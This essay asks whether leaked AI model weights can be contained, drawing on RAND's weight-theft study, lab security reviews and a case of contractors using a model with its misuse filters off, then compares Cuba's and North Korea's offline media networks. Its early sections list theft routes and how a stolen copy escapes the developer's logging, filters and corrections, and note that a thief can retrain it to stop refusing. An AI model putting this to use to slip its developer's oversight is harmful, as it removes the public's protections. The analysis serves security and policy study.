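# What offline media smuggling networks suggest about containing leaked model weights

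## What leaked model weights are, and what it would mean to contain them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. This is why AI companies guard the weights of their strongest models, and why it matters what anyone could still do to contain a leak.

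Films, news and software have long got past guards to reach people who have no internet, or only a slow or censored one. They travel through offline networks, the people and equipment that pass files on without the internet by carrying drives from hand to hand or running cables between houses. Several governments have tried to stop this traffic, with mixed results. Their attempts show what happens when an authority tries to suppress a file that many people want, and many people would want leaked weights too.

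### How a model runs, and who controls it

Large language models, which run chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, process text in pieces called tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. To produce an answer, software turns the user's text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the model's weights, which stay fixed. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

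Training the weights is the expensive part, and a thief avoids that cost. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight theft (RAND, 2024), which cited a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only two more things, computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. The computing power is estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, though that figure assumes the thief already has access to the machines. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the files themselves.

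How big the files are follows from a simple formula:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers. A small model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap USB stick. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are much larger, and RAND already put them in the terabytes in 2024.

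Most users never have access to these files. The developer keeps the weights on servers, and users send text in and get text back through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs do the same. Nearly all of the developer's control depends on this arrangement, which lets it log requests, block dangerous ones with separate filter programs, suspend accounts, and correct or retire the model for everyone at once.

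An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows both the strength and the weakness of that control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters meant to block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this only through an outside tip, but it shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors had not taken any weights. If they had, shutting off their access would not have stopped them from running the model on other hardware.

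Once someone else runs a copy of the weights, requests go to that person's machine, where the developer doesn't see them and the filters on the developer's servers don't apply. The new holder can also train the model further, for instance to stop it from refusing harmful requests, and the developer's later corrections won't reach that copy. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know for months that a second copy exists.

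### Leaks, releases and distillation

Weights leak when they leave the developer's control without permission, whether through a break-in, an insider or an outside partner with legitimate access. RAND listed 38 ways to reach the weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff, planting job candidates and smuggling portable devices into the building. It found that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irretrievably, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

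In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that, as RAND points out, securing any particular copy has no value. The same is largely true of a leaked model that has spread widely. But before a release, a developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and decide not to publish it, whereas a thief takes whichever version is within reach, which might be an internal one with little safety training. Containment is worth discussing only because a leak can also stay small, with one buyer holding one drive.

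Distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its files. Someone sends a hosted model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model's weights imitate the original more or less closely, and the imitator has to pay for the training. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that Anthropic has described one such case as a covert campaign on an industrial scale. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic blames seven labs based in China, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, for distillation campaigns since February 2026.

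RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because its study covers mimicry as well as theft. For containment, distillation and theft call for different defences. A distiller's questions pass through the developer's servers, where staff can spot the pattern and close the accounts, but staff cannot see how a leaked copy is used. Even perfect security for the weight files would not stop a distiller with a valid login.

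### Four goals that go by the name of containment

To contain a leak is to limit who holds or can use the weights. (AI safety researchers also talk of containing a model when they mean keeping a running system inside its test environment, which is a separate problem.) People who say that a leak can or cannot be contained may have any of four goals in mind:

1. No copy outside the developer. A single stolen copy defeats this goal, unless someone recovers it before the holder duplicates it. Even then it is very hard to be sure that no duplicate exists.
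2. No copy with a named adversary, such as a particular government or criminal group. Other people may have the files, so long as this one does not.
3. No easy public access. A determined person with the right contacts may still get the weights, but a curious one with a search engine cannot.
4. Delay before wide use. Everyone may get the model in the end, and the aim is to put off the day when large numbers of people are running it.

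Keeping every copy inside the developer would achieve the other three goals as well, but achieving one of those three doesn't necessarily achieve the others. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it to itself, the named adversary has a copy, but the public is no closer to having one. Each goal also needs its own test of success. Anyone can check whether a search turns up a working download, but finding out whether a foreign ministry has the files takes intelligence work. A goal of delay has to specify how long and for whom.

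Suppose a technician at a data centre copies an unreleased one-terabyte model onto a portable drive. The technician sells the files to the intelligence service the developer most feared, then posts them on a file-sharing network. The developer finds out on the third day. Large hosting sites remove the files within hours of the developer's takedown notices, but several hundred people already have complete copies and keep sharing them. Anyone who can follow the instructions in a forum post can start a download.

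Running the model takes a server with several expensive processors. Few of the downloaders own one, and the big cloud companies agree to turn away customers who try to run the model on rented servers. After five months, somebody produces a quantised version that works on a good home computer and is still worth using.

In this story, the response failed at three of the goals within the first week, and nothing the developer did later could reverse that. Copies existed outside, the feared adversary had one, and the public could download the rest. But for five months very few people could use the model. The developer might have spent that time running its own copy over widely used software, so that the makers could fix the flaws it found before anyone with the leaked copy exploited them. Most of the delay came from the hardware shortage. The cloud companies' refusal helped, and the removal notices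 contributed little. The delay's value would depend on how people used the time and how soon someone else published an equally strong model. If a rival was going to do that within six weeks, the remaining months were worth much less.

### What a thief could take at the end of 2026

RAND's study grades a developer's security on five levels, according to the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

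| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | One of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Access controls on sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
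| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The SL4 hardware limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the files. If the equipment lets out at most one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave over the network. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Someone could also bypass the network by carrying the weights out on a drive, so SL4 prohibits devices near the place where the weights are stored. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. A few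 thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes her remark. The remedies Rosen named are cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information, all of which could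 slow the companies' work on new models.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact grade, but a weaker reason to doubt the main finding, because Anthropic had already conceded much the same thing. Faisal notes that in its August 2026 risk report, the company said its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that the other frontier developers fall short of that standard too. It also said its safeguards were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

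In May 2025 Anthropic amended the security standard for its stronger models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Before then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the people a developer must stop, so a company with this exclusion would have trouble claiming the full level. The exclusion also matters for the comparison with smuggling, because an employee who walks out with a drive is the weight thief most like a courier in an offline network.

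The models that such a thief could steal have also changed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

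A model kept internal still has to run somewhere and be used by staff. Anthropic disclosed one such model, called Model 2, in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that employees were using it heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. If the weights of a model like that leaked, the leak would be its first release, before any public testing and before anyone outside the company had seen what people do with it.

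So at present neither company can promise to keep its weights from a capable state, and those weights may belong to models that the companies themselves hesitate to publish. One could conclude that everything depends on preventing the theft and that planning for what happens afterward is pointless. The history of smuggled media seems to support that conclusion. Offline networks defeated the censors who tried to keep films, news and software from people. Model weights are also files that people can copy and carry, so it would follow that nobody can contain them once they have leaked.

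## Cuba's weekly package and Havana's street network

Cuba has had two large offline networks, and the state treated them very differently. El Paquete Semanal, the weekly package, is about a terabyte of films, series, music, apps and news that people carry around the island on drives. SNET, short for Street Network, linked tens of thousands of homes in Havana with cables and rooftop antennas, and its users shared much of the same material. The government took over SNET over the summer of 2019, but the package was still circulating in 2026.

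People wanted the files on both networks and could copy them, so neither demand nor ease of copying explains why only the package survived. The obvious explanation is that a pocket-sized drive is easier to hide than a rooftop antenna. But the government may never have seriously tried to stop the package. In that case, its survival would be poor evidence about leaked weights, which some authorities would try very hard to suppress.

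Both networks grew up because few Cubans could get online. Dye, Nemer and colleagues, in *El Paquete Semanal* (2018), cite an estimate that between 5 and 25 per cent of Cubans had internet access in 2014, and that only 5 per cent had full access, usually at work. The government began opening public Wi-Fi hotspots in 2015, but they were slow and expensive. The Pulitzer Center's *Cuba* (2017), a long report from Havana, gives a price of 1.50 CUC an hour and an average salary of $25 a month. (The CUC, or convertible peso, was a Cuban currency worth one US dollar.)

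### From the studio to the viewer

Dye and colleagues interviewed 53 people in Havana between December 2015 and July 2017: 36 consumers, 16 sellers and one of the people who compile the package. They also bought parts of it, followed sellers on their rounds and spent hours in the shops. They found that only three studios compile the package, and they gained access to one, which a man they call Juanito ran from his apartment.

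Juanito, who was 27, had three desktop computers and a satellite dish inside a fake water tower on his roof. His girlfriend studied the television schedule and told him when to record. Other helpers each downloaded one kind of material, such as films or music, wherever they could get a connection, including at universities and government agencies, and brought him the files by hand. The studio cut the commercials, sometimes added subtitles and sorted everything into folders. Juanito also kept out pornography and anything anti-government.

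A lot of the material was Cuban. Every week the studios copied all of Revolico, a classified-ads site, so that people without internet could look for jobs, flats and car parts. One restaurant owner paid 1 CUC a week to advertise her new delivery service and said her sales had gone up substantially. At the Deltavisión studio, the Pulitzer Center's reporter watched an employee replace a breakfast-cereal commercial in a documentary with an advertisement for a Havana restaurant.

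The studios sold the finished package for about 5 CUC to sellers, whom Cubans call *paqueteros*. Every week, Juanito's business partner flew to Santiago de Cuba, the second-largest city, with drives for the sellers there, and bus and taxi drivers took copies to other provinces. Deltavisión gave a parcel to a motorcycle messenger, who passed it to the driver of a night bus to the resort of Varadero.

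Many sellers had other jobs. One woman sold the package along with guava pies on her morning round. An 18-year-old who rode a bicycle taxi supplied restaurants with USB sticks that held only music videos, so the owners could plug them straight into a television. Others ran shops in their front rooms, where a customer could hand over a USB stick and ask for a good soap opera. Maykel Molina Gutiérrez, a deliveryman whom the Pulitzer Center's reporter followed, charged about 3 CUC to lend a customer a drive for 24 hours. His customers copied only what they liked, because there was too much to watch, and then returned the drive.

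People did a good deal of copying after the last sale. A mechanic called Juan had a friend who sold the package and dropped off a drive every Thursday night. Juan copied all of it, and the friend collected the drive the next morning. At another man's workplace, colleagues collected 15 pesos a month and copied the package onto four or five office computers, where everybody could take what they wanted.

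In an offline network, a hub is a person, shop or site from which many others get their copies. Deltavisión had only about 40 paying clients, but its material reached as many as 2 million people, or up to about 50,000 per client. The front-room shops and office computers were smaller hubs. It would take mathematics to work out how much copying would slow down if a few hubs disappeared. Hubs also have power over content. When Juanito deleted a file, it disappeared from every copy further down his chain unless somebody put it back.

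People added and removed material at every stage. Renier, a seller whose 100 customers were mostly religious, removed whatever he thought obscene or contrary to Christianity. Others walked around the city looking for shows that their own supplier had left out. The package existed as many overlapping versions, with no master copy.

A terabyte filled a typical drive, so sellers and studios deleted most of the files each week to make room for the next package. They kept only the most popular items and series that were still running. Sellers with more storage could offer older films. The office with the shared computers still had a package from a month before.

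Because of this turnover, the package depended heavily on its hubs. If all three studios had stopped work, Cubans could have gone on swapping old films, but fresh news and new episodes would have stopped arriving within days. A leaked model wouldn't need a weekly supply, because it would only have to get out once and would stay available for as long as one person kept the files and was willing to share them. So even if a government had cut off the package's new material by closing the studios, that wouldn't show that anyone could contain a leaked model.

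### What the figures rest on

Estimates of how many people use the package differ enormously, and none comes with a count. In January 2015, The Christian Science Monitor's *No Internet in Cuba?* reported tens of thousands of users. Dye and colleagues give about three million, citing a 2017 *Wired* article. The Pulitzer Center put it at about half the population, which would be more than five million.

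Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting users. If one person pays for a drive and ten friends copy from it, that could count as one user or eleven. Even so, the figure of tens of thousands looks too low. The Pulitzer Center reported that the business brought in at least $1.5 million a week, which at 3 CUC a delivery would mean at least half a million sales a week.

The revenue figure also has no stated basis, and neither does the accompanying figure of 45,000 workers. Together they imply about $33 a week per worker, close to the $40 that Gutiérrez and his partner were each taking home. That makes the estimate believable, though whoever produced it may have extrapolated from earnings like theirs.

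The starting date is uncertain too. Dye and colleagues put it around 2011. The Pulitzer Center says 2008, as does Coyula in *From the cassette to 'the package'*, noting that desktop computers first appeared in Cuban shops that year. Renier told his interviewers that he had been selling the package for six years, so he must have begun between late 2009 and the middle of 2011. There may not have been a clear first issue, since Gutiérrez had dealt in VHS tapes and DVDs before he moved to drives.

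The price figures are more reliable, because the researchers talked to buyers and sellers and bought parts of the package themselves. They found that it cost between 2 and 5 CUC. Celecia Pérez (2020) gives a range of 1 to 5 CUC, depending on the day of the week, and adds that updates eventually became daily because customers wanted new material as soon as possible.

### Homes joined by cable and antenna

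SNET had no connection to the internet. It began in 2011, when groups of video-game players started connecting the small networks they had built in their neighbourhoods. Pujol, Scott and colleagues measured it from the inside in April and May 2017 with the help of its operators, some of whom chose to remain anonymous (*Initial Measurements of the Cuban Street Network*, 2017).

By then nine large communities had linked up. Each had a central connection point, which users called a pillar, and directional antennas joined every pillar to at least two others. A pillar could serve tens of nodes, which local administrators ran from their homes. Each node could serve up to about 200 users in the surrounding streets by cable or Wi-Fi. Several hundred part-time administrators maintained the network with equipment they had bought second-hand or salvaged from businesses.

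Users could play games, chat, post on forums, read a copy of Wikipedia and take courses from the online-learning company Coursera. They could also download the package, which Gutiérrez uploaded every week for free. The most popular forum had 56,000 registered accounts. Unlike the figures for the package, this is an actual count, but it differs from the number of users because one person could open several accounts and many users never registered. *In Cuba, gamers lament what they see as the end* (Sesin and Matos, 2019) reports an estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 users.

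SNET was a slow way to move a terabyte. Administrators usually required a link of at least 20 megabits per second (Mb/s) between a node and its pillar. There are eight bits in a byte, so the time needed to send a file is:

time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte at 20 Mb/s would take 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days. In practice it would have taken much longer, because the administrators allowed large transfers, including downloads of the package, only between 3 a.m. and noon. Outside those hours, some servers cut downloads to about one kilobyte per second. The table compares the possibilities, assuming nobody else is using the link.

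| How the terabyte travels | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 20 Mb/s link, running day and night | 4.6 days |
| 20 Mb/s link, 3 a.m. to noon only | 12.3 days |
| 120 Mb/s, the average traffic measured at the core of SNET | 18.5 hours |
| Lent drive, copied at 23 megabytes per second | 12 hours |

With the time limit, a user on a 20 Mb/s link could never have finished downloading one package before the next came out. The link could carry at most 81 gigabytes in a morning, or about 400 megabytes for each of 200 households sharing it equally, which is perhaps one episode of a series. Juan the mechanic got the whole terabyte while he slept. An external hard drive can easily reach the speed in the last row, and he could have copied two drives at once if his friend had brought two.

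So anyone who wanted the entire package had good reason to use a drive, as would anyone copying a one-terabyte model. The cables and antennas were better for games and conversation, which a drive can't provide.

### How the ministry took SNET over

On 29 May 2019 the Ministry of Communications (MINCOM) published Resolutions 98 and 99. They would take effect after 60 days, and owners of private networks would then have another 60 days to comply.

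On paper, this was a liberalisation. The opening of *Resolución 99* (2019) cites a 2011 regulation on organisations' private data networks. The new rules allowed individuals to have networks too, provided that they didn't charge for the service. But a cable could no longer cross a public street. MINCOM's regional director in Pinar del Río explained that in a city, a wired network had to stay within the owner's block. Wireless equipment could transmit at no more than 100 milliwatts, which he said would reach about 400 metres. Anyone importing such equipment needed a permit, and according to MINCOM's explanation of Resolution 98, the authorities would hold devices that arrived without one.

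The 100-milliwatt power limit did the most damage. A house that lost its cable could still connect to a neighbour over Wi-Fi, but SNET couldn't keep its nodes connected to one another at that power. According to *One Network to Connect Them All*, an article in the Cuban political magazine La Joven Cuba, the rules would have left many small private networks cut off from each other.

SNET's administrators proposed changes to the rules. At a meeting on 9 August, ministry officials told them that the rules would stand, that anyone who broke them would receive a written warning, and that the state's youth computer clubs, the Joven Club, would provide the service instead. The next day a crowd of mostly young people gathered outside the ministry, and officials came out to talk to them. On 11 August the two sides agreed that the rules would not change, but that SNET's services would move to the clubs'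 new network and the administrators could work for the clubs for a salary.

Some administrators accepted the state's offers at once. Others called a second protest for 17 August, but by then the state was also using threats. Sesin and Matos found a heavy police presence at the ministry and no protesters. Several people who had planned to come wrote afterwards that plainclothes officers had kept them from leaving home. One SNET user said that state police had visited him and threatened him with prison, and had done the same to others, mainly administrators.

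La Joven Cuba's writer was fairly sympathetic to the government's handling of the dispute and preferred to call the outcome a collaboration, but concluded that strictly enforcing the rules would disconnect the vast majority of users. Larry Press, an American professor who follows the Cuban internet, asked in *Questions Raised by the Takeover of SNET, Havana's Community Network* (CircleID, 2019) how many homes were close enough to a club to connect, and whether anyone would compensate SNET's members for what they had built.

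Users lost a network that they ran themselves, but the takeover didn't delete any files. Some SNET games and services moved to the clubs' servers, and whatever people had on their own computers stayed there.

### Could the state find the drives, or did it not look?

SNET's physical visibility certainly made it an easier target. *Internet-human infrastructures* (Jacobs and Dye, 2020) describes cables strung between houses in view of the street. The antennas and radios on the roofs were so easy to find that thieves kept stealing them, and some operators moved their equipment indoors or put it in electrified boxes. A network link has to stay in one place while it works, so an inspector who misses it today can come back tomorrow, whereas a courier with a drive will have moved on.

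Satellite television offers a useful comparison, because many of the package's shows came from it. Elio Héctor López, a music promoter who calls himself a co-founder of the package, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that he used to run satellite television to his neighbours by cable. Police raided these networks and disconnected whole neighbourhoods, but they tolerated the drives. (Another producer has publicly called López a fraud, so his claims about his own role need caution. The raids don't depend on his word alone, since the report also describes the authorities' routine attempts to stamp the system out.)

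This supports the idea that cables, unlike drives, attract raids. It also shows the limits of raiding, since López and his competitors put the cables back each time the police removed them, and people later bribed government telecom clerks to install them underground. With SNET, the ministry went much further. It outlawed the long links, hired some of the people who ran them and offered a replacement, while the police frightened others.

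The timing is harder to explain by visibility, because SNET's cables had hung over the streets for eight years. Pujol and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the authorities knew about the network and had taken no systematic steps against it, apart from sporadic local crackdowns. They also argued that SNET would be resilient because nobody was in charge of all of it, so if one part went down, the rest would keep running. That was reasonable to expect after an equipment failure or a raid on one neighbourhood, but the argument did not cover a rule that applied to every long link at once, or a government that could negotiate with the administrators one pillar at a time.

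The package was sold openly. Dye and colleagues bought theirs in a shop with a flashing, rainbow-coloured sign. Sellers advertised on Revolico, and promoters put their phone numbers on the album covers they designed. Deltavisión had a government licence to produce and sell CDs, and it paid taxes. If the police had wanted to close the main source of the package, they could have started with the tax records. Finding every drive may have been impossible, but there were only three studios.

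So the open trade more likely survived because the state allowed it. Köhn (2019) argues in *Unpacking El Paquete* that the government largely tolerated the package as long as its compilers kept out overtly political material. In October 2015 the former culture minister Abel Prieto told state media that some of the package was mediocre but that banning it would not be "intelligent". A police detective told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the package was officially illegal, that he had occasionally subscribed himself, and that nobody would arrest a customer. López thought the package suited the government because it kept people quiet.

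The government preferred to compete with the package by offering its own weekly compilation, La Mochila ("the backpack"), at the youth computer clubs and official cybercafés. *Lessons from El Paquete, Cuba's Offline Internet* (Pinargote Bravo, Gómez Marcheco and colleagues, 2018) compared the two and described the state's version as less popular.

Self-policing alone did not guarantee toleration, though. SNET's rules set a penalty of at least three months' disconnection for threatening the country's security or stability, distributing pornography or bridging the network to the internet. Administrators also dealt with political and religious debate case by case. The ministry still shut it down as an independent network.

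The difference has a few plausible explanations. According to CircleID, SNET and similar networks in other cities may have connected as many homes as the home internet service of ETECSA, the state telecom monopoly. That made SNET a competitor in a business the state kept for itself. SNET also let thousands of young people talk to one another every evening, which the weekly package doesn't. The ministry justified the new order on technical grounds, saying it would prevent radio interference and widen access. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered most.

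It is also hard to tell how much the package owed its survival to official toleration and how much to the portability of the drives. Prieto may have considered a ban unintelligent because he expected it to fail. In that case, the drives helped protect the package by discouraging officials from trying to ban it, but this is a guess about what officials expected. Cuba never closed the studios and shops and then hunted for the drives, so the package can't show whether a similar network would survive a government that did.

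Cuba does offer evidence of a more limited kind of control. The state got three studios and many sellers to filter the package for it, apparently without having to search anyone's drive. Several consumers even praised the package for being clean. The filtering was incomplete. Pornography still circulated on DVDs and through USB swaps on the street, and Deltavisión once slipped in television coverage of President Obama's visit. But people who wanted forbidden material had to look for it elsewhere. Among the goals for containing a leaked model, this comes close to preventing easy public access but does nothing to stop determined seekers.

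It worked because the hubs had something to lose. A licensed studio with staff and advertising income has good reason to delete a risky file, and so does a website that hosts thousands of legitimate AI models. Someone who passes on stolen weights for political reasons, or sells them once to a single buyer, doesn't have the same incentive.

### A near-ban, and the package in 2026

In 2024 the government seemed to change its mind. Decree 107, which came into force that September, listed 125 activities closed to private business. OnCuba News' *La distribución del paquete semanal no está prohibida, asegura funcionario* (2024) quotes item 61, which covered film exhibition and making films and series available to the public on digital media. Many people took this as a ban on the package. Social networks and independent media reported official warnings to sellers and alleged police operations.

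Ernesto Vila González, head of the national copyright centre, denied that there was a ban. He said the decree concerned public screenings, and that copying from one drive to another for personal or family use was reproduction, which remained legal. Sellers needed a licence and a contract with the artists' rights agency, which they paid monthly. OnCuba News pointed out that his reading would make the two halves of item 61 mean the same thing.

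Labour officials in the province of Las Tunas gave a different explanation, according to CiberCuba's *The Cuban government denies that it has banned the Weekly Package* (2024). They said existing disc sellers, whose licences covered copying, could continue, but the state would issue no new licences. If officials stick to that, the legal trade can only shrink as sellers retire or emigrate. Such loose wording also leaves local officials free to decide which sellers to act against.

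Evidence about the trade since then is thin. *Cuban Woman's Request for Survival Reality Show Sparks Laughter in USB Shop* (Salinas, 2026) retells a Facebook post from August 2026 about a queue in a shop that copied series onto USB sticks. The woman who wrote the post joked that she didn't know whether the shop was legal or whether she should say she had gone to buy pastries. One humorous post can't show how many shops remain, but it fits the 2024 picture of a trade carried on openly without anyone being sure it's allowed.

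Cubans need offline copies more than they did a few years ago, because the internet connections that had begun to replace the package are getting worse. In March 2026, elTOQUE's *This Is How Internet Is Being Rationed in Cuba* described ETECSA rationing access by time slot. By June, Wi-Fi zones were disappearing and mobile coverage was failing, according to *Cuba vuelve a quedarse sin internet* (Sánchez, 2026). In August, *Trump's blockade of Cuba has created an upside-down world* (Rodriguez, 2026) described electricity that came in 20-minute spurts.

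14ymedio's *Los cubanos necesitan 58 horas para descargar GTA VI* (2026) reports that downloading Grand Theft Auto VI, a 210-gigabyte video game that came out in November, would take 58 hours and 20 minutes at Cuba's average broadband speed, which works out at 8 Mb/s. Blackouts average 20 hours a day, which leaves four hours of power, so the download would take more than two weeks even if it could resume after each outage. Copying the same amount of data from a drive at 100 megabytes per second takes 35 minutes. Shops also need electricity to copy files, but they use far less per film than downloading would.

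But this game is harder to pass around than a film. The boxed copies contain a download code instead of a disc, so shops have no disc to copy. Players also need a console, and a PlayStation 5 costs between $600 and $850 on Cuba's informal market. Someone on the minimum wage would have to work for more than two years to buy the game alone. Many Cubans who got the game's files would have nothing to run them on, and the same is true of most people who might download a frontier model.

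### Sharing by phone and memory card

Elsewhere, people have spread media with even less organisation. Dye and colleagues draw on studies of Indian cities, where distributors supply films and music for money or social standing. One study found that the many middlemen had decentralised piracy and gradually improved people's digital skills. Another found that the desire for entertainment was enough to get people past social, financial and technical obstacles. Traders in West African markets have run a similar business, filling phone memory cards with songs that customers then pass to friends.

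The main difference from Cuba is how many people depended on such sharing. In Bangalore and New Delhi, those who could afford it had a faster alternative, while in Havana almost everyone relied on the package. That may be why only Cuba developed studios, weekly deadlines and couriers who travelled by plane.

People can also share files without going to the shop. Apps such as Zapya, which is popular in Cuba, connect two nearby phones directly by Wi-Fi, so they can exchange files without using the internet or paid data. Each phone that receives a file can then send it on. Phones have too little storage for a terabyte package, but they can hold a film or a small AI model. At 10 megabytes per second, a 3.5-gigabyte model would take about six minutes to transfer.

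In this kind of sharing, anyone with a copy can supply others, and nobody needs a licence, storefront or roof antenna. The methods the Cuban state used on SNET and the package's compilers would achieve very little here. To stop it, a government would have to target the people who hold the files, as North Korea does with severe punishments.

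## Smuggled media in North Korea

Unlike Cuba, North Korea sends police to search homes for foreign films, and it has sent people to labour camps or executed them by firing squad for sharing the films. The country has no public internet, and the state runs every television channel, radio station and newspaper. These conditions should give force its best chance of stopping an offline network, but people still watch South Korean dramas. Since 2020, however, the dramas have become harder to get and much more dangerous to pass on.

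### How the drives get in, and who pays for them

The trade began as an ordinary business. *A Quiet Opening* (Kretchun and Kim, 2012), a study by the research firm InterMedia for the US State Department, traces it to the famine of the late 1990s, when the state's system for distributing goods broke down and people turned to markets to survive. Traders crossing the Chinese border brought in cheap disc players and films. In July 2011, a DVD cost about 50 cents at a Pyongyang market and a player $13. USB sticks and memory cards, which are easier to hide and copy, were only starting to spread.

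Activists send media too. The BBC's mid-2025 report *North and South Korea are in an underground war* describes how Unification Media Group (UMG), a non-profit in Seoul, prepares its drives. Every month, staff load recent South Korean dramas, songs and news onto drives and sort them by how dangerous they would be to own. Romance series count as low-risk and programmes about democracy or human rights as high-risk. Partners then carry the drives in from China. The BBC estimated the traffic at thousands of drives a month, but it is hard to tell how much of what people watch comes from activists rather than traders.

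Viewers pay the traders, while the activists have relied mainly on American public money. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea's Window on the World Is at Risk of Closing* (2025) names the State Department's human rights bureau and the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds, as the main sources. Private donors also contribute. NK Insider's *Report on HRF-Supported USB Distribution into North Korea in May* describes deliveries that the Human Rights Foundation, an American charity, helped pay for.

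Most North Koreans get foreign films from someone they know. UMG and its news service, Daily NK, interviewed 50 residents by phone after the government tightened the law in 2020. According to Asia Business Daily's *96% of North Korean Residents Have Watched Korean Dramas or Movies*, 64 per cent had borrowed foreign videos from family or relatives and 50 per cent from friends, but only 22 per cent had bought them at a market. Nine in ten watched with their immediate family. Liberty in North Korea's *Foreign Media in North Korea* adds that swapping drives makes friends and neighbours trust each other more, because both take the same risk.

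This network has no openly advertised shops like the one in Havana, so the police depend heavily on informers. In June 2026 they arrested two young men in Pyongsong who were watching the South Korean series *Bon Appétit, Your Majesty*. Seoul Shinmun's *‘폭군의 셰프’ 몰래 봤다 끌려간 北 평성 청년들* (2026) reports that a friend who was watching with them had tipped off the police and helped catch them in the act.

### How many people have watched

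Researchers can't survey North Koreans freely, so most of the figures come from people who have left.

| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kretchun and Kim, using a 2010 survey | 250 refugees and travellers in China | 48% had seen foreign DVDs, 27% had heard foreign radio, 24% had seen foreign TV |
| Seoul National University, 2011–2020 | 1,241 defectors who had left the year before | Over 85% had seen South Korean media at least once, about 45% frequently |
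| South Korea's Ministry of Unification, published in 2024 | 6,351 defectors | 83% of those who arrived after 2016 had watched foreign videos, against about 8% before 2000 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | 36 people inside the country | 34 had come across foreign media |
| UMG and Daily NK | 50 people inside the country | 48 or 49 had watched foreign videos |

Taekbin Kim (2025) gives the university's figures in *Hallyu (Korean Wave) in North Korea*, and The Independent reported the ministry's. CSIS, a Washington research institute, commissioned the survey of 36 people. The last row gives two numbers because The Korea Times' *North Koreans still watching South Korean media despite brutal crackdown* (2023) reports 96 per cent, while Asia Business Daily reports 49 out of 50. InterMedia's *Compromising Connectivity* (2017) concluded that access had grown markedly since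 the 2012 study, but that the state was determined to regain control. CSIS notes that InterMedia interviewed 350 people face to face for a further survey in 2018.

These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. Defectors come disproportionately from the provinces along the Chinese border, where foreign media is easiest to get. The Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organisation in Seoul, has interviewed 265 people who left under Kim Jong Un, and 204 of them had lived in just two of those provinces. The choice of sample can noticeably change the results. When InterMedia deliberately recruited people from inland for its 2010 survey, the share who had watched foreign television fell.

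Surveys of defectors may also overstate how many North Koreans watch foreign media, because watching it may lead people to leave. Sokeel Park of Liberty in North Korea told the BBC that most recent defectors say foreign media motivated them to escape. The surveys inside the country avoid this bias, but they are tiny and include only people whom an outside organisation could safely reach. UMG also sends in the media it asks about.

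The rise from 8 to 83 per cent is more convincing than any single figure. Defectors were an unusual group in the 1990s too, so the bias would have had to grow enormously to produce that increase.

None of this evidence shows how far viewing fell after 2020. Someone who watched one film in 2015 will always count as having watched "at least once", even if they never receive another drive. The large university survey ended in 2020, just as the crackdown intensified and escapes almost stopped.

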